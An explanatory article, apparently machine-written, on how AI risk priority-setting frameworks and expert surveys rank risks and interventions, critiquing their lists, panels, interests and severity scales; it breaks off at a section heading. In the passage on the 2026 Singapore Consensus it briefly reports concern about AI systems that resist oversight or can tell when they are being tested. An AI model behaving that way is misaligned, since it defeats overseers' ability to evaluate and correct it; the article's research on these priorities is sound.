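# How AI safety policy priorities are ranked and how the rankings are used to choose interventions

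## What a priority-setting framework for AI risk is

A priority-setting framework for AI risk is a published procedure or document that ranks AI risks, goals or measures by stated criteria, to help people decide where to spend limited money and attention. Governments, charitable foundations and research groups all produce them. They range from a hundred pages of expert ratings to little more than a list of subjects on which a foundation will accept applications. The risks they cover include the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, systems that escape human control, and slower harms such as unemployment or the concentration of power.

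Priority-setting frameworks are needed because people have identified so many AI risks and proposed so many ways to deal with them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier review, which lists 1,725 risks documented in 74 existing frameworks. By early 2023, one database held 443 policy ideas, some of them gathered from private documents, and by July of that year there was a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*.

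No funder can pay for all of this work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers what an extra $10 million over two years would achieve in each of 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Funding every area at that level would cost $1.05 billion. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving says it typically prefers to begin with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Even the maximum, $4 million over two years, would cover less than half of the $10 million for one area.

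Staff time is also limited. Coefficient Giving closed the call in January 2026 and moved staff to looking for gaps in the field themselves, although it expected its giving on AI governance to grow. Legislative time is even scarcer, because a bill needs drafting, hearings and votes. Many ideas are far from ready for that, and Coefficient Giving says that even policies it thinks valuable typically need more development and debate. Someone therefore has to choose what to prioritize, with or without a ranking. O'Brien and colleagues worry that without one, money will tend to go to the most visible laboratories and the prevailing lines of research.

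### From a risk down to a project

People who write about AI priorities work at four levels of detail, from broadest to most specific: a risk, an intermediate goal, an intervention and a project. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as an aim more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than any particular intervention. The think tank gives "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" as a comparable goal in global health. An intervention (or measure) is a specific action that someone could fund, require or carry out. A project is one piece of that action, with a team and a budget.

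The theft of a model's weights is one example of a risk. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from the research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids that expense and can then remove the model's safeguards with a small amount of further training. Better security at AI companies is an intermediate goal that addresses this risk, and security audits are an intervention that serves the goal. The most specific level is a project that a foundation could fund next month, in this case a written audit standard that specifies which documents an auditor must see, which tests to run, whom to interview, how to sample and how to report.

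| Rung | In the example | A rival at the same rung |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Theft of a model's weights | False information on a large scale |
| Intermediate goal | Better security at AI companies | International agreement on AI rules |
| Intervention | Security audits | Tamper-proof hardware that holds the weights |
| Project | One written audit standard | Software that automates part of an audit |

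Each level contains several options. Against theft of model weights, Gekker and colleagues recommend audits, but also a national strategy to deter foreign governments, hardware that keeps the weights sealed while the model runs, and background checks on staff. They suggest seven projects for audits alone. So a reader can accept that theft is a grave risk without accepting the case for audits, let alone for this audit standard.

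Each step down also rests on an assumption about cause and effect. Funders call the chain of these steps a theory of change. Here, the chain is roughly that companies submit to the audit, the auditors find the weaknesses a real intruder would use, and the companies repair them. Any of these steps can fail. Gekker and colleagues, whose agenda recommends audits, warn that companies may learn to satisfy the checklist without improving their defences. The agenda also leaves open whether audits reduce thefts. One of its seven suggested projects would study whether different assessors reach the same verdict and whether companies that score well suffer fewer incidents.

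Names for the levels vary, which causes some confusion. The experts convened by Gekker and colleagues rated a final list of 68 "projects". The published agenda calls the top-ranked ones "priority areas" and lists new "suggested projects" under each. Individual authors wrote these suggestions later, from their own knowledge and experience, and the expert panel did not score them. The ranking therefore places audits seventh for importance but does not cover the audit standard. A funder who wants to act on the ranking still has to choose among the suggested projects without it.

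### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Three criteria recur across these documents, sometimes under other names. Importance is how much harm solving a problem or carrying out a successful measure would prevent. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra money or effort would produce. Neglectedness is how little others already do about a problem, and so how much one more contribution would add.

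The three criteria, importance, tractability and neglectedness, come from philanthropy. According to the encyclopedia entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the criteria as quantities that can be multiplied, in a version that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later presented. Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the middle terms and gives the good done per extra dollar.

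The last factor explains why neglect matters. A million dollars enlarges a $10 million field by 10 percent and a $1 billion field by 0.1 percent. If both problems are equally grave and respond equally to a given percentage increase in funding, the same money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research money, or about twelve times as much per death.

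Few people who rate AI measures do this arithmetic in full. Most give marks out of five, and the criteria can then overlap. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that the informal version can lead to double counting. For instance, a rater might mark a problem as tractable because nobody has yet taken the easy first steps, and as neglected for the same reason.

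Tractability is the least stable of the three criteria, since it depends on how much money the rater has in mind. For a budget of $10 million over two years, respondents surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated several kinds of security engineering, including access control and management of the keys that protect model weights, as highly important but not tractable. O'Brien and colleagues took this to suggest that the work needs larger, longer programmes. A government with a defence budget could see the same low rating as an opportunity. Coefficient Giving now puts somewhat less weight on tractability than in its early years, and much more on importance, after finding that a cause that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five.

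### Four kinds of document

Rankings of risks are at the top level. For the largest recent one, Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and may revise their own. The approach comes from risk management rather than philanthropy. Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to order risks by likelihood and impact and then spread their effort in proportion to expected harm. A funder who considers tractability would object to the second half of that advice, because a severe risk that nobody knows how to reduce would take up most of the budget. Funders can't tell from a severity score alone whether any affordable measure would reduce the risk.

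Rankings of measures, such as the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, are meant to fill that gap. The order depends heavily on the criterion. A national deterrence strategy ranks first on importance, while an open library of security guidance and training material ranks first on cost-effectiveness.

Other documents list the work to be done without ranking it. The best-known recent example is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025). Despite its title, O'Brien and colleagues count it among the overviews that don't explicitly try to rank research directions. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* is also unranked. It sorts research into work that clarifies problems, identifies options or argues for particular policies, and its author estimates that it captures at best about 70 percent of the research on many of its questions. Unranked agendas are useful for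 ranking because anyone who wants to rank needs a list first. O'Brien and colleagues took much of their list from an existing overview.

Funders' calls for proposals operate at the lowest level, where applicants request specific sums. Coefficient Giving invited applications in six subject areas: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. It did not rank the areas or set a quota, and intended to support any proposal that met its general bar for funding. The audit standard from the example would have been a natural candidate, because the call mentions both cybersecurity for model weights and third-party audits.

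A call of this sort does determine which projects are eligible. Coefficient Giving excluded AI governance work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A project on discrimination in hiring software, for example, would normally be excluded before anyone compared it with the audit standard. This exclusion is also a blunt form of ranking, so people who put present harms first have reason to look at the eligibility rules before the scores.

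### Where the practice came from

The criteria date from around 2013, but for years nobody published a list of AI measures scored against them. A 2021 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who then led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, gives part of the reason. Its central point, which he quoted in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), was that it was "difficult to know which 'intermediate goals'" would, if achieved, clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

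Muehlhauser's team could not find good uses for money as fast as it wanted to give it away, partly because it could not tell which goals were worth funding, or even which would do more good than harm. He had spent hundreds of hours on the question with other experienced people in the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower progress in AI would lower the risk. He cautioned newcomers that several people, including him, had tried to clear this up, and that it was not obvious they had made any progress.

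A reader who had helped governments plan for the long term objected in a comment on the post, arguing that the work was neglected and probably quite tractable. Serious attempts would have left traces, such as published lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises or efforts to build consensus, but the reader had seen very little of this. Staff at several research organisations had also said that nobody was doing the work. The reader had found it fairly easy to name goals that should win wide agreement, for example that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions at a critical moment. It was then easy to derive concrete policies from these goals, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

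Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of such work existed but was private, and that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already share its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments more competent on AI lacked consensus, because some people thought it harmful and others thought it would not matter much.

Expert surveys followed within two years. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, asked 229 people how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. It received 107 responses and shares the results only with readers who request access. In May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey on what companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) should do. Their summary reports overwhelming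 support among 51 experts for many practices, including third-party audits of models. In April 2023, Muehlhauser noted that much had changed and offered twelve tentative goals for US policy.

The surveys supported the objector only on the feasibility of listing goals and collecting opinions on them. It is less clear whether this work had been neglected, since Muehlhauser says a fair amount of it had stayed private. The surveys did not resolve the harder part of Muehlhauser's problem, which was that his colleagues disagreed about whether particular goals would help or hurt. A questionnaire can measure that disagreement but can't settle it. Broad approval doesn't produce a ranking either, because an expert can favour audits, risk assessments and a dozen other practices at once without saying which should get the first million dollars.

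Researchers began to force that choice in 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues ranked technical research areas by multiplying ratings of importance and tractability. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues divided importance by the effort a measure would take and by the number of efforts already under way. Their single score combined all three of Karnofsky's criteria in some form.

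## Choosing what is ranked and who ranks it

The organisers of a ranking list the candidates and choose who will rate them before anyone gives a score. A research area left off the list can't be ranked, and a panel of cryptographers would probably order the same list differently from a panel of labour economists.

### Building the lists

Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, took their list of risks from the AI Risk Repository, a database that team member Peter Slattery had compiled with others. The compilers found that most of their 1,725 risks fitted into 24 subdomains, so each subdomain combines up to about 70 entries on average. The subdomains are grouped into seven domains of uneven size. Six subdomains cover social, economic and environmental harm and another six cover failures of AI systems themselves,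 but only two cover privacy and security. Saeri and colleagues also considered the categories in the US government's risk management framework for AI and the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, but found them too narrow, too closely tied to particular rules, or too detailed or too general for a survey.

In their survey for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate research areas rather than risks. They drew their list mainly from a 2024 overview of open problems in the safety of large language models, by Usman Anwar and colleagues, and revised it over about three weeks in talks with some 15 experts. The finished list had 105 areas in 20 categories. They included only technical areas, which excluded governance research, and favoured work on the model itself or its immediate surroundings, such as the hardware it runs on. They defend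 this scope as a way to cover one kind of work in detail and leave the rest to later surveys. As a result, nobody can use their ranking to argue that technical research deserves money more than policy work does. Respondents suggested 16 more research directions, but too late for anyone to rate them.

Gekker and colleagues invited 30 senior people to hour-long interviews and spoke to five of them. They turned their notes into a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts then brainstormed further ideas in small groups. The researchers removed duplicates, which left 68 projects for the participants to score.

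Gekker and colleagues kept changing their list after scoring the projects. They first selected the ten projects with the highest importance and the ten with the highest cost-effectiveness. They write that two projects appeared in both groups, but their table of scores shows only one, the security audits. The other, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, ranked eleventh on importance. The selection therefore contained 19 projects. The team merged three similar ones, on sharing threat intelligence and incident reports, into a single area, which left 17. They then added background checks for staff, which ranked eleventh on cost-effectiveness, making the published total of 18 priority areas.

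This merging affected the order because the merged area took the rank of its best component on each list. Its three components had scored 46.75, 37.89 and 32.50 out of 100 for importance. Their average, 39.05, would have placed the merged area fifth, but the published table ranks it second. On cost-effectiveness, the average of the three would have placed it outside the top ten, but it is ranked sixth.

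Audits ranked second of 68 areas on cost-effectiveness, but the published list of the ten most cost-effective areas omits them, even though two other areas appear in both published lists. A funder who read only the summary tables would conclude that audits are important but not among the most cost-effective areas.

### Overlapping, split and missing categories

The MIT list has separate categories for "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The weapons category covers people who use AI as a weapon, for instance to write malware or design a pathogen. The capabilities category covers abilities of the AI system that could cause mass harm through misuse, through an accident, or because the system pursues the wrong goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap, and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. In their supplementary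 notes, they describe the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive, but in a footnote to the main text they say only that the compilers filed each risk under the most relevant heading.

The two categories tied for the highest severity score. If much of the harm behind the two scores is the same, it takes up two of the top five places and keeps another risk out of the top five. This overlap is a bigger problem for anyone who allocates effort in proportion to expected harm, because they would allocate effort to the same bioweapon risk twice.

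When experts pick a few risks instead of rating every one, overlap between categories has the reverse effect and splits the vote. Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel to name up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8 percent, followed by "disinformation and influence" with 22.1 percent. "Loss of consensus reality", the fear that people will no longer share a common set of facts, had 21.6 percent. Between 22.1 and 43.7 percent of experts chose at least one of these last two, depending on how many chose both, so a single category for damage to public information might have come first. But merging weapons and cyberattacks with dangerous capabilities would also have raised that category's share, to between 26.8 and 48.4 percent. Which worry leads this vote therefore depends partly on how the repository divides risks into categories.

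Broad categories can group risks that need different interventions. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state that builds autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf tool, and hardly any measure would address both. Saeri and colleagues accepted this because finer categories would have made a long questionnaire too burdensome. The breadth of a label also affects scores in the ranking of security projects, because Gekker and colleagues lowered a project's cost-effectiveness score for each existing effort "specifically directed" at it. Fewer efforts will match a narrowly worded project, so narrow wording tends to raise the score.

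The MIT list also mixes causes with outcomes. A lack of transparency in AI systems rarely kills anyone directly, but it can let a faulty medical system go uncorrected. One expert gave it a low chance of harm, reasoning that other categories already captured its consequences. Another thought opaque systems had already caused deaths, citing misdiagnoses and aircraft crashes. The two may agree about how much harm opacity leads to and differ only on which category to count it under. "Competitive dynamics", the pressure on developers to release systems too early, has the same problem, because most of the damage from a race would fall under other items on the list.

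The clearest failure concerns AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have interests that people can harm. The team asked about it because the repository includes it. But the severity scale covered ten areas of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, and none of them was harm to AI systems. Experts were told to adapt the human and civil rights column. One expert thought there was a more than 99.999 percent chance that the risk amounts to nothing, but that in the remaining cases the suffering could be many times greater than that of all factory farming. Experts can't record that view on a five-point scale whose top level begins at a million human deaths. Another expert was thinking of the harm that people would do if they wrongly believed that AI systems had welfare.

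Saeri and colleagues sensibly left AI welfare out of their main figures, put the data in a supplement, and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. They also say the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. However, their headline statements about "all 24" risks still include AI welfare.

A category can also drop out of a ranking after the organisers have listed it. O'Brien and colleagues excluded any area that fewer than three people had rated for either importance or tractability. That removed 29 of the 105 areas, including all 20 in the four categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. It also removed "auditing mechanisms" and methods to limit the concentration of power. The IAPS ranking therefore covers 76 areas and gives no information on whether audits deserve money. Fairness research is unranked,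 which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a low rank.

### A list that nobody has to win

Some groups have avoided these problems by not scoring the items on their lists. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what safety research the world needs. A committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had written a draft based on earlier reviews and research agendas. Participants commented on it in writing and in person, and it went through several rounds of changes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts technical research into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Like the IAPS list, it excludes policy research.

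The document's main achievement is its list of participants, which includes people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. These organisations compete, and some of their governments distrust one another. The drafters looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals would gain from sharing, and compared them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. A numbered ranking would have made agreement harder. Participants whose specialties ranked low would have had a reason to object, and a company might have been reluctant to endorse a text that placed its own safety programme near the bottom.

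IMDA, the Singapore government agency whose staff helped coordinate the writing of the Singapore Consensus, describes its contents as the research problems "considered to be of highest priority". These range from better benchmarks to forecasts of AI's effects on society, and a funder with $10 million can't tell from that description which to support first. The funder also can't see how firmly the experts agree. A survey can show where experts are split by reporting the spread of their ratings, but a text that records points of broad consensus has no obvious place for an idea that half the participants thought vital and the other half thought useless. Extra money might matter most for such ideas.

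*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written after a second meeting in May 2026, makes some choices among priorities. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part. Their summary calls three subjects critical in light of the past year: the growth of misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist oversight or can tell when they are being tested. The new edition also moves "societal resilience", society's capacity to cope when prevention fails, from a subsection to a fourth main group. It gives no scores, but comparing the two editions shows which subjects have risen in priority, and the summary gives reasons, such as the growing number of incidents.

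The new edition also groups its priorities by policy area, including child safety, mental health, cyberattacks and loss of control. The contributors judge the science on child safety comparatively mature and say progress now depends mostly on common standards and adoption. A score for the importance of research might have hidden that advice, because a serious problem can need very little new research.

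The three lists share some sources, which matters when counting how many of them agree. The committee for the 2025 edition drew on Slattery's repository, the source of the MIT list, and on the overview by Anwar and colleagues, the main source of the IAPS list. When a subject appears in all three documents, these shared sources are part of the reason.

### Three ways to collect judgements

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which researchers have applied to expert forecasts since at least the early 1960s. Their study ran online from September to November 2025. In the first round, experts rated the risks they knew about and had the option to explain their ratings. In the second, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous written comments, and could revise their own answers. The third round repeated this with the new results. The software filled in each expert's earlier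 answers, so they only had to enter changes.

The repetition is meant to remove disagreement caused by misread definitions or missed arguments, so that only real disagreement remains. Anonymity should stop people from deferring to a famous name. In the published comments, one expert raised their rating of schools' exposure to the risks of interacting AI agents from minimal to high after reading others' points about how widely students and teachers now use such tools. Another expert read the comments on unreliable AI systems and did not change their rating.

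Anonymity doesn't remove every pressure to conform, since an expert who sees a chart with a tall bar in the middle may drift towards it without having learned anything. Summaries can also steer experts, and on at least some questions they saw an AI-generated summary of the comments above the comments themselves. For questions about who is vulnerable or responsible, Saeri and colleagues declared consensus only if at least 90 percent of answers fell within one point of the median. They did not require consensus on severity, the study's main result. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, and the study reported the averages.

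A one-off survey is cheaper and keeps each answer independent. O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs open from December 2024 to March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew, read a short description of each area and rated it without seeing anyone else's answers. However, any misunderstanding stays in the data. If one researcher reads "control mechanisms for untrusted models" broadly and another reads it narrowly, their scores still go into the same average.

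Gekker and colleagues held their workshop in person. Participants received the project list in advance, and each small group had a trained facilitator. They scored the projects for importance on their own before discussing their reasons, which limits the most confident speaker's influence on the scores but not on the list, because the brainstorming came first. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. This helps officials speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether one sector's views prevailed.

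Seven people who were not at the workshop later estimated how hard the projects would be. Each did so in a separate one-hour video interview, with a facilitator who could explain the scoring guide but not offer opinions. Two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts. Each cost-effectiveness score therefore combines the judgement of three separate groups, which prevented an enthusiast for a project from both inflating its importance and playing down its difficulty. But the 68 projects included a national deterrence strategy and government background checks, which are difficult mostly for political and administrative reasons. All seven effort raters had a background in AI and cybersecurity, and only four also had experience in AI policy and national security.

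### Who took part

| Study | Method | People approached | People who took part | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Delphi study, three rounds | 826 by tracked invitation, others through an open form and networks | 272, of whom 214 finished all rounds | 34 to 163 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | One online survey | 515 | 53 | 3 to 16 in the ranked areas |
| Gekker and colleagues | Interviews, a workshop and separate effort ratings | 30 for the first interviews, about 20 for the effort ratings | 5 interviewees, 14 at the workshop, 7 effort raters | At most 14 for importance and 7 for effort |

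About one in ten of the people O'Brien and colleagues invited replied. Saeri and colleagues received 163 completed surveys from 826 tracked invitations, or 20 percent. Both rates are well below the 47 percent for Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey. Low response rates could bias the results if the people who replied differ from those who didn't, and it is risky to assume they don't on a subject as divisive as AI risk.

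The research teams recruited experts in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues had picked example papers for each of their 105 areas, and they invited the first authors, some co-authors and other specialists. Saeri and colleagues wrote to people in their own database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also posted a public form for experts to volunteer and approached others through professional networks. Subtracting the 163 tracked replies leaves about 109 participants, or 40 percent of the panel, who came through the form or those networks. Applicants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Gekker and colleagues used personal invitations and professional networks, and tried to balance the sectors.

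These methods produced different panels. Of the 43 IAPS respondents who described themselves, 84 percent worked in machine learning or computer science and 7 percent in public policy, and only one was employed mainly by a government. The security workshop had seven participants from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The MIT panel was the broadest by profession, but its geographic range was narrow. Universities employed 45 percent of those who named an employer, while only nine people worked at leading AI companies and 12 in government. North America and Europe accounted for 79 percent of the panel, with two people from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

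Averages also don't show how few people gave some of the ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the area that came first in the IAPS survey. If one of them had changed their rating by one point, the average would have changed by a third of a point. The smallest group in the MIT study was the 34 people who rated environmental harm, and the same change by one of them would have moved the average by 0.03 points.

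### Disclosed interests

Gekker and colleagues open by disclosing their commercial interests. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming (staged attacks that look for weaknesses) to AI developers and governments. Two of the three are co-founders who hold shares. The authors disclose that Irregular may profit if people adopt the paper's recommendations, and they name four that match its services: red-teaming specifications, audit protocols, public-private investment in security, and security standards. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and they link three more recommendations to his company. By their account, at least seven of the 18 priority areas could bring business to a company that one of them works for or helps run.

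RAND's main safeguard against conflicts of interest was peer review. It chose reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations, gave them the full disclosure before they started, and asked them to check whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the conflicted authors. It also helps that workshop participants and outside raters, rather than the authors, supplied the importance and effort scores.

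Irregular's interests could still have influenced the ranking earlier in the process. Its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the two organisations together ran the interviews behind the first 60 projects. People who sell audits will think of audits when they make a list, even if they mean to be impartial, and a reviewer of the finished paper can't tell which projects a different team would have thought of. The scores show no clear bias in Irregular's favour. Irregular doesn't sell national deterrence, which ranked first on importance. The odd omission of audits from the cost-effectiveness list worked against the company, though it also moved red-teaming specifications from third place to second.

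The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the MIT study. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank reviewed the study's design but had no say in how they collected, analysed, interpreted or presented the data. Two of the paper's many co-authors work at the bank. The five core researchers declare no competing interests and say that no author who had one took part in the design or analysis. They also published all the data, which is the most useful safeguard for sceptical readers.

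A bank has a stake in some of the questions because it uses AI systems that other companies build. The study asked experts how much responsibility for each risk lies with developers, with organisations that deploy AI, and with regulators. The panel gave developers and regulators the largest share, which suits a bank. There is no sign that the funder steered this result, and the panel's reasoning, that developers make the design choices, is common. A design review is still a concern because it happens when the categories and wording are set, and public data can't show which questions the team might otherwise have asked.

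Participants also have interests, though nobody asked them to declare these in as much detail. O'Brien and colleagues report that 52 of their 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and open to progress with $10 million, and they interpret this as a strong signal for funders. But researchers asked to rate their own field would be expected to answer this way. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. They propose asking respondents for their specialty in the next edition and taking it into account.

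### Do panels favour their own concerns?

Critics who put present harms first reasonably argue that these panels come from a fairly small professional world and reflect its worries. All three teams recruited partly through people they knew or knew of, and some people worked on several of the documents. Buck Shlegeris of the research organisation Redwood Research co-wrote the security agenda, contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, and gave feedback on the IAPS survey. Stephen Casper coordinated the writing of the 2025 Consensus, was a lead writer of the 2026 edition, and co-wrote the MIT study. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

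For the IAPS survey, O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations about evenly across categories. When some categories attracted few answers, they wrote to 45 more specialists, but still no area in fairness, ethics, accountability or privacy received enough ratings. They suggest that the many machine learning academics among the respondents may have favoured topics popular in that field. The questionnaire may also have discouraged some people from answering. It defined importance as reducing the risk of harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion, so a researcher who studies biased hiring software could reasonably have decided that the survey was not for them. Readers cannot tell from the missing ratings whether people lacked interest or lacked confidence in the survey.

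Self-selection could push the MIT results in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that experts who rate only their own subjects may be especially worried about those. They chose specialists anyway, because few general forecasters could tell 24 technical risks apart.

Their data also support a good reply to the critics. About 100 of the 272 panellists claimed expertise in unfair discrimination and 106 in privacy, against 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Weapons finished in the top five for severity and discrimination did not, but security specialists had not outvoted fairness specialists, because each group rated its own subject. People who know discrimination well rated it less severe than people who know weapons rated weapons. If every group exaggerates its own subject to a similar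 degree, the exaggeration would leave the ranking largely unchanged, though it would still inflate the probabilities.

I find this reply persuasive against the charge that one faction packed the panel.

The severity scale itself is harder to defend. Its levels treat more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy as equivalent, and they place discrimination in the top level only when it amounts to global systemic oppression. Someone had to decide on these equivalences, and technical expertise can't settle them. The team adapted the levels from two existing frameworks and tried them out on six experts.

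None of the three studies put such questions to the public, although the MIT panel judged users and other affected people most vulnerable to nearly every risk. O'Brien and colleagues recommend public surveys or workshops for future rankings. Most people could not say whether $10 million would improve the protection of model weights, so their tractability scores would be of little use. But they can judge as well as any engineer how many lost jobs or wrongful refusals of credit should weigh as much as a death.

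## Ranking the risks by likelihood and severity

Risk managers usually rank risks by multiplying each risk's likelihood by the harm it would do. Under this rule, a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion ranks equal to a 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion, because the expected loss is $10 billion in both cases. If a risk has several possible outcomes, the manager multiplies the probability of each outcome by its harm and adds up the results. Governments use versions of the rule in their national risk registers, and Saeri and colleagues use it as the starting point for their ranking, citing ISO 31000.

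The rule works best with good records and a common unit of harm. An insurer, for example, can count last year's house fires and put a dollar figure on each. Nobody has a record of AI-enabled pandemics to count, and people disagree about how many power cuts are as bad as one rigged election. Saeri and colleagues therefore used expert estimates instead of records and a five-level scale instead of a common unit.

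### The scale and the two scenarios

The scale describes each level of severity in ten areas of harm. Three of the areas show how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
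| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, human and civil rights, and privacy. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any one area, so a financial crash can qualify even if nobody dies.

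The financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in that range. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey thought that was too low, and estimates of the damage from some existing risks already exceeded it. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion and decided against adding a sixth level, which would have made the questionnaire harder.

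Experts estimated the chance of each level under two scenarios, both covering the five years from September 2025. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The team chose five years because a three-year horizon might have led experts to focus too much on current systems, while ten or fifteen years would have added a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful.

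### The five most severe risks

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. These are the five with the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
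| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |

Power centralisation is the risk that AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands. False information covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation is a separate risk on the list.

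The team calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the same set of answers and recomputing the average each time. The intervals show how much a figure depends on who took part, but they don't account for the possibility that the experts as a group are wrong. Even so, the intervals overlap a good deal. The upper end for false information, 18.1 percent, is above the lower end for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 percent, so the order within the top five is very uncertain.

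Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected harm. The team calculated it by multiplying the number of each severity level by the probability experts gave that level, then adding the results. Suppose one risk has a 50 percent chance of causing substantial harm and a 50 percent chance of causing severe harm. Another has a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm, 30 percent each of severe and substantial harm, and 20 percent of minor harm. Both have a mean severity of 3.5, although only the second could kill more than a million people.

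The two come out equal because each step up in severity adds only one point to the score, even though in the financial column it multiplies the loss by a hundred or more. If all the harm from false information were financial, its 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe would contribute at least $12.8 billion to the expected loss. The other 87.2 percent would contribute at most $8.7 billion, because the lower levels stop at $10 billion. More than half of the expected loss would therefore come from the catastrophic level, even though false information has the lowest chance of catastrophe in the table.

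Dangerous capabilities and false information, the first and fifth risks, differ by less than 2 percent in mean severity, but a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is about two-thirds more likely. This difference matters to anyone who follows the advice to spread effort in proportion to expected harm, because the mean severities alone suggest nearly equal budgets for the two risks.

### How the order changes with the criterion

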